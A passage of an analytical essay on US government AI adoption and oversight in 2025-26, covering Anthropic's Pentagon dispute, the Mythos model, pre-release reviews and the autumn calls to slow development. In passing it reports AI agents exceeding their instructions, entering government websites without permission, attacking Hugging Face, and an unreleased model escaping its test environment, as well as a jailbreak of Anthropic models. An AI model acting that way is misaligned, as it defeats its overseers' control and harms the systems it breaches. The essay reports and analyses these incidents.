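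- Companies and other groups with better AI would gain power at the expense of democratic institutions, and agencies might be unable to supervise them.
- A government that waited might adopt AI in a rush during some crisis, with little time for testing and few experts of its own.

The last of these is the most persuasive because it holds even for someone who wants the government to use less AI. An agency that will automate eventually is better off making its early mistakes with weaker systems. But Vaintrob acknowledged that steady adoption could also backfire if officials got used to the risks and came to want more automation than they could handle.

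She also warned that automated military systems might escalate a conflict, and that foreign governments might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government spending, she added, would attract more investment into AI, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous models. She advised against concentrating on military uses and was more interested in civilian agencies, such as those that test AI or enforce export controls. The Pentagon already accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts.

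A serious objection is that an agency which depends on AI companies will regulate them less strictly. If a department runs its payments or intelligence analysis on one company's model, a regulator who wants to suspend that model after an accident would have to shut down part of the government. The company's engineers may also be the only people who understand the system well enough to say whether it is safe. Vaintrob listed this danger herself and proposed hiring more technical staff, preventing extreme concentration in the AI market and separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it.

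She would reply that officials who never use AI also depend on the companies to explain what it can do. That is true, but a regulator can get a second opinion on an explanation much faster than a department can replace a system it uses every day. So the argument depends largely on whether the government can change suppliers.

There is no sign that the essay influenced the Pentagon. Forethought published it in April 2025, when the military had been buying AI for eight years and had already started to use Claude. The essay shows that some people had the motive critics suspect, but not that they had an effect.

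### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how easily the government could change suppliers. Anthropic was more established in the national security agencies than most of its rivals, and it says its first federal deployments came more than a year before its July 2025 contract. According to its later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific policy, and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

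Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 made the demand a rule by requiring new contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine records that the government may legally buy, such as those of people's movements and web browsing, into a picture of anybody's life. He also wrote that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, although weapons that do so might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to help with research on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

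Neither argument involves extinction. Amodei used the word "existential" only to describe the importance of using AI to defend democracies. He also boasted that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The industry's best-known source of warnings was thus promoting many military uses of AI in the same statement in which it resisted two.

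The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which is why two courts have ruled on the matter. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that no American company had received it before.

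### Claude in the war with Iran

By then the United States was at war with Iran, which it and Israel had attacked on 28 February, two days after Amodei's statement. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, now a much larger system run by the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. This is plausible, since the Pentagon said in its July 2025 announcement that generative models were already available inside Maven. If the reports are right, the military was using Claude in the war the same week it declared Anthropic a security risk.

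Claude's role remains unconfirmed. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. A company may be unable to find out how the military uses its model on a classified network, which weakens any usage limit, including the two Anthropic was defending.

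### The courts and the other suppliers

Anthropic sued in California over one of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations, and on 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the other (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It initially won in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March in a 43-page ruling critical of the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed one company's financial loss against interference with how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

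The final rulings split the same way. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the California court ruled for Anthropic in late August, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's freedom of speech. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

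That reasoning could apply to other developers, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor". CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* also reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

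Other companies filled the gap quickly. On 1 May, while both cases were pending, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection to put their AI on classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) also reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the five months since its launch. Similarly, Google left Maven after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over much of the work.

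A company can therefore lose access because of its safety stance without slowing the customer down much. Anthropic's loss was large but not total. The ruling does not bar its products from the rest of the government, and even officials who defended the blacklist considered its Mythos model an exception. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the model "a separate national security moment". Officials will apparently tolerate a company if they think its model is indispensable.

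The dispute also bears on the objection to Vaintrob's argument. Having many suppliers protects the government from a company's demands, but whether it protects the public depends on what the government wants. With seven alternatives, the Pentagon depended on no single company and could punish one that displeased it, and it used that freedom to get rid of safeguards. Trump's June memorandum then told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable or materially change an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval.

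### How much of the pace the warnings can explain

Mock's claim would be easier to believe if adoption had been fastest under the officials most receptive to the warnings. Biden's administration was more receptive than Trump's, but Trump's pushed military AI harder, while Biden's combined its push with rules on bias and human oversight. Mock could answer that Hegseth accepted the message about AI's power and ignored the danger. That may be so, but he could easily have learned of AI's power from other sources, such as the models themselves or the companies' salesmen.

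Other changes between 2023 and 2025 would have sped up adoption anyway. The models became good enough to be useful for planning and analysis. The companies also became more willing to sell. OpenAI's rules prohibited military use until January 2024, and in February 2025 Google withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons. Military staff also seem to have wanted the tools, judging by the numbers for GenAI.mil. Ukraine put partly autonomous drones into service because Russian jamming kept cutting the link between pilot and drone, a problem unrelated to AGI forecasts.

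Sullivan is the one senior official known to have planned for short timelines, and the timing of Biden's memorandum gives a rough upper limit on their effect through him. If the memorandum would never have existed without short timelines, and Hegseth would still have ordered his rush in January 2026 for the reasons he gave, the general push for adoption would have come about 15 months later. The actual effect was probably much smaller, because Anthropic's first federal deployments came before the memorandum and Sullivan had reasons to hurry that did not depend on AGI. For extinction warnings alone, there is no comparable official or decision on which to base an estimate.

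This estimate covers only the warnings' influence through the White House. The warnings may also have had an effect by helping to start the companies that now supply the Pentagon, but that effect can't be measured from the procurement documents. The best places to look for a larger effect would be the classified annexes and the drafts of Biden's memorandum. An early draft with a date for AGI that was later removed would be especially relevant.

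## Before and after two warnings in 2026

Procurement papers record officials' stated reasons but seldom show whether a particular warning changed anyone's mind. Two episodes in 2026 make this easier to study, because both centred on Anthropic and took place under the same president. In April the company held back its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at hacking software. In September one of its researchers resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone, and the heads of the leading companies then asked for slower development. Outsiders could test what Mythos could do. The September warnings came after real attacks by AI agents, but relied mostly on arguments about later models.

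### Mythos Preview

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were very bad that spring. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in February Trump had written that the government would "not do business with them again". Officials were also still opposing AI safety rules. Platformer reported that they had pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on safety and transparency.

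Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, saying the model surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company let only selected organisations use it, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. But Jack Clark of Anthropic said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months.

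David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fearmongering the previous October, took this warning seriously. He said on his podcast that any alarm from Anthropic might be part of a "Chicken Little routine", but he thought this one was "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model good at writing code would also be good at finding mistakes in it. Officials also had evidence from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier models, able to break into poorly defended systems.

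On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to use Mythos, and that one fear was an attack on the financial system. One official complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and admitted it was succeeding.

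That complaint is about as close as anyone in government has come to confirming the access claim. But it is hard to tell how much the agencies listened because Anthropic had told them the model was dangerous, and how much because they could use it to find security flaws in their own systems. Another official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products, which suggests that usefulness mattered a lot. Lobbying may have helped too. Anthropic spent more on it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

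### The return of pre-release review

In the first week of May, the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on AI, and that one option was a formal government review of new models. The same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed such agreements in 2024, under Biden, but Trump's officials had mocked the idea a year before the new agreements.

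Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, and the dates fit, but some of the plans were older. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a proposal for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government. One of the two people who described the proposal said work on it had started before Anthropic released Mythos.

Staff changes may also have mattered. Sacks had stepped back from day-to-day work on AI policy earlier in the year to join a presidential advisory council, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that influence was shifting to a wider group, including Bessent, Wiles and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bessent was responsible for the financial system, so a model that could break into banks concerned him more directly than it had Sacks.

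The order took another month. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported on 13 May that officials disagreed with one another and were short of time before Trump's summit in China. Trump signed it on 2 June, in private and without notice. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, he suggested in the order that companies share their newest models with the government for a 30-day review before release. The companies had hoped for help against state AI laws but did not get it. Altman was on Capitol Hill the day after the signing to promote OpenAI's own plan, which included compulsory review.

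### Nineteen days offline

Ten days later the government went far beyond a suggestion. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* traces the dispute to Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon had found a way to "jailbreak" Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable, which means getting round the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Bessent.

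On 12 June Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, phoned Amodei and then sent him a letter imposing export controls. Such controls normally restrict what a company can supply to foreigners, but Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline altogether. Amodei called back that night, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, and the National Security Agency thought the changes were not good enough and got the company to make more. Anthropic released the models again on 1 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold while the company talked daily with officials about its release. By 10 July both companies had government approval for their latest models, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said would have been unthinkable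 a few months earlier.

This was much tougher than Biden's order, which had only made companies report their training runs and test results. Amazon's report of a specific flaw triggered it, so it was not a direct result of Anthropic's warning. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same flaw. If they are right, officials may have thought a jailbreak mattered more in a model that could hack a bank, which would make the April warning part of the cause. Or officials may have been quicker to act against a company they disliked. The hold on GPT-5.6 favours the first explanation, since OpenAI had not quarrelled with the Pentagon.

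### Oversight and adoption together

The government adopted Mythos while learning to supervise it. By early May the NSA was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, and White House officials were looking for ways around Trump's ban on Anthropic. Six weeks later the NSA was helping to decide whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. The agency's experience with Mythos probably made it a better judge, but it also had an interest in keeping access to a tool it used.

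Anthropic, which had warned about Mythos, wanted to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, but the White House objected. According to Platformer, officials cited security and also worried that Anthropic would have too little computing power left for government customers. Anthropic denied that it would run short.

This gives the adoption claim some support, because agencies asked for Mythos within days of hearing how dangerous it was. However, Mock complains that officials believed advertisements for an all-powerful technology, whereas these agencies wanted Mythos for a job it could already do. They discussed hackers and banks, not extinction or the date of AGI. Trump evidently saw no conflict between supervising AI and buying it, since he signed his memorandum on faster adoption by national security agencies three days after the order on reviews.

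The oversight was improvised, and companies could not easily find out what it required. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the situation in August. Private rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. Anthropic could keep engineers in Washington until officials were satisfied, but a start-up might not have engineers to spare.

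The government would probably have changed course even without Anthropic's warning in April, but later. Clark expected rivals to match Mythos within months, and in July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. That attack might have alarmed officials much as the warning did, about three months later.

### A resignation and an essay

Company leaders were already discussing a slowdown before Coxon resigned in September. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of Anthropic and OpenAI were among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

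ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) adds that the company thought its Astra model had reached, or might soon reach, the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework. Altman wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if models improved faster than safety work. The pause was short, but it is a better example than most of a company holding back because of its safety framework. It began three weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have caused it.

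Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

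If that is true, it counts against the theory that companies use danger as an advertisement, because the executives were playing the danger down. Outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard in private, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an admission that a company would be unlikely to use as advertising.

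Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
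- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman endorsed the essay that weekend, promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and wrote that no American competitive pressure should "justify recklessness". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes Musk's full endorsement, "Dario is right."

### From "hoax" to accord

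The first official replies were hostile. Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, wrote the day the essay came out that companies should "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, and doubted that their motives were "purely altruistic", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate.

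On Monday 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him as asking when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Sacks, by contrast, suspected that the companies would gain from the rules. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change, which made it a question of loyalty to him.

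Trump seems, however, to have accepted that the government might restrain a particular model while refusing to slow the industry down. He boasted in the same series of posts that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, presumably a reference to June. In a phone call to a technology conference that day, quoted in CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, he said that "we have to be a little bit careful".

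In the week before 28 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases entered government websites without permission, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, but as in August it was responding to what its own models had done. It was also still selling AI. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI was promoting more than 20 launches at its conference the next day.

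On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that its controls worked, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that the accord has no penalties and the signatories did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply.

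*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Each could claim that he had got what he wanted, since the companies promised outside evaluation, a weaker form of Amodei's first step, and also agreed to police themselves, as Sacks had told them to. They promised nothing about the pace of development. Their promise to make sure that models do not hack systems "in unintended ways" suggests that the summer's attacks influenced the wording more than fear of extinction did.

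The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

In his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, announced during President Xi Jinping's visit in September. The hotline resembles the third step of his plan, but the governments may well have been working on it already. On 8 May, four months before his first essay, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) mentioned reports that the two countries might coordinate on AI.

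The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, took the toughest federal action of the autumn. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Companies must answer a subpoena, unlike the accord, which they can break without penalty. The commission had begun its inquiry in the summer, so the incidents are a more likely cause than anything Coxon or Amodei wrote in September.

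### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says the calls seem meant to win over investors before the share offerings and the midterm elections. He thinks the largest companies are presenting themselves as the safest bet, and that this will make it harder for smaller ones to raise money.

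Anthropic's conduct fits this better than OpenAI's. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning itself proves little, because companies have to tell American investors about serious risks, and Anthropic could hardly leave out one that its chief executive had just described in public. OpenAI, however, postponed its offering, and Altman said it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". An executive whose only aim was a successful share offering would have gone ahead with it.

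Wimbish and Dayen (2026) offer a different financial explanation in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They say the companies spend so much on development that they may need to slow down anyway. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the end of September, so even if it was short of money, it had a way to raise more without slowing down. Wimbish and Dayen also call the proposed coordination "cartelization", and rivals who agree to develop products more slowly do resemble a cartel, whatever their reasons.

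Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds everyone equally would preserve Anthropic's lead. That advantage does not explain why Altman and Musk agreed, unless they expected Anthropic to have to give up the most. Karpf's main objection, that the companies should not be left to regulate themselves, applies even if Amodei is sincere.

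Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly complained to the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the center and wanted to choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for an organisation that evaluates models, so he has a stake in who does the work. His complaint is only partly fair, because Altman had promoted compulsory review in June and Amodei's essay called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators too. But the accord did leave the choice of auditors open.

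Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the new warnings distracted from AI's existing dangers, especially its use in war. The autumn's events give this version of the distraction hypothesis little support outside military AI. Data centres remained a major election issue, and in the week of Coxon's resignation Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

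Daniel Kokotajlo, who says he advised Coxon before Coxon's resignation, objected to the companies' response from the other direction. He told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it to do something good. Events partly support him, since within three weeks of the resignation Trump had an accord he could point to when asked for a law. But Trump had already opposed such a law, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the election, so the accord did not displace a bill that was close to passing. The stronger proposals in Congress that autumn also suggest that some of the political will survived.

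Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training. Both statements are true. OpenAI's is better evidence of sincerity, because pausing training is a bigger sacrifice than making a policy statement. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into government websites, so it also had self-interested reasons to pause.

### Lost goodwill

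By late October the companies had annoyed people in both parties. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that politicians and their staff were tired of hearing executives promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Another Republican senator, John Curtis, said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans than the AI industry.

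Moreno's letter is good evidence that the warnings themselves lost Anthropic some support, but several of the other complaints had different causes. Officials were angry that Amodei had met Trump on 29 September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told them on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. One official accused it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. These officials wanted to hear about the incidents sooner, so they were not complaining of too many warnings. Anthropic's leaked draft bill then added to the distrust.

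OpenAI had similar trouble. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, told Curi and Fried that he lost trust in OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and after the company withdrew from a hearing. A senior Democratic aide said that OpenAI was easy to reach and direct about its disagreements, but that the industry became slow and indecisive when it had to commit to regulation.

Amodei still had access to Trump after losing goodwill, and was at his table two weeks after Trump had mocked him by name. A company can also lose goodwill while the policy it says it wants becomes more likely. Khanna, who has proposed a "kill switch" for rogue AI, wants to restrain AI executives partly because he distrusts them. Moreno's annoyance is a bigger problem for the advocates, because a law would probably need some Republican votes.

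### Why the responses differed

The table compares the two episodes, counting days from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April and from Coxon's resignation on 8 September.

| | Mythos Preview | Calls to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Hacking | Loss of control and extinction |
| Early White House response | Meeting with Amodei after 10 days | Trump's "hoax" posts after 6 days |
| Main voluntary measure | Order suggesting 30-day reviews, after 56 days | Accord on self-policing, after 21 days |
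| Compulsory action | Models offline for 19 days | Subpoenas, in an inquiry begun earlier |

One explanation is that officials respond to an ability they can test but resist a prediction they can't. Something similar may have happened inside OpenAI. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The company paused training only after the attacks.

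But the requests also differed. In April Anthropic had something agencies wanted and asked them for little in return. In September Amodei and Altman wanted to slow an industry that Trump relied on for economic growth and for a lead over China, and he might have refused whatever evidence they brought. Trump also wrote his "hoax" posts seven weeks before the election. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season. Democrats were calling for stronger rules, so if Trump had agreed with Amodei, he would have been agreeing with his opponents.

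The two episodes were also not independent. By September the government already had a way to review new models, so Trump could say he had the danger under control, and he had less to concede short of a law. Security incidents also occurred between the two episodes, and the accord may have been a response to those attacks rather than to the essay. If so, the calls to slow down achieved even less than the table implies.

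The Hugging Face attack also suggests that a demonstration alone is not enough to make officials act. By the time Amodei wrote his essay, OpenAI had admitted that its models carried out the attack, and METR had investigated it. Trump still refused to slow the industry down. Two cases are too few to be sure why, but the drawbacks of what Amodei was asking for probably mattered at least as much as the quality of his evidence.
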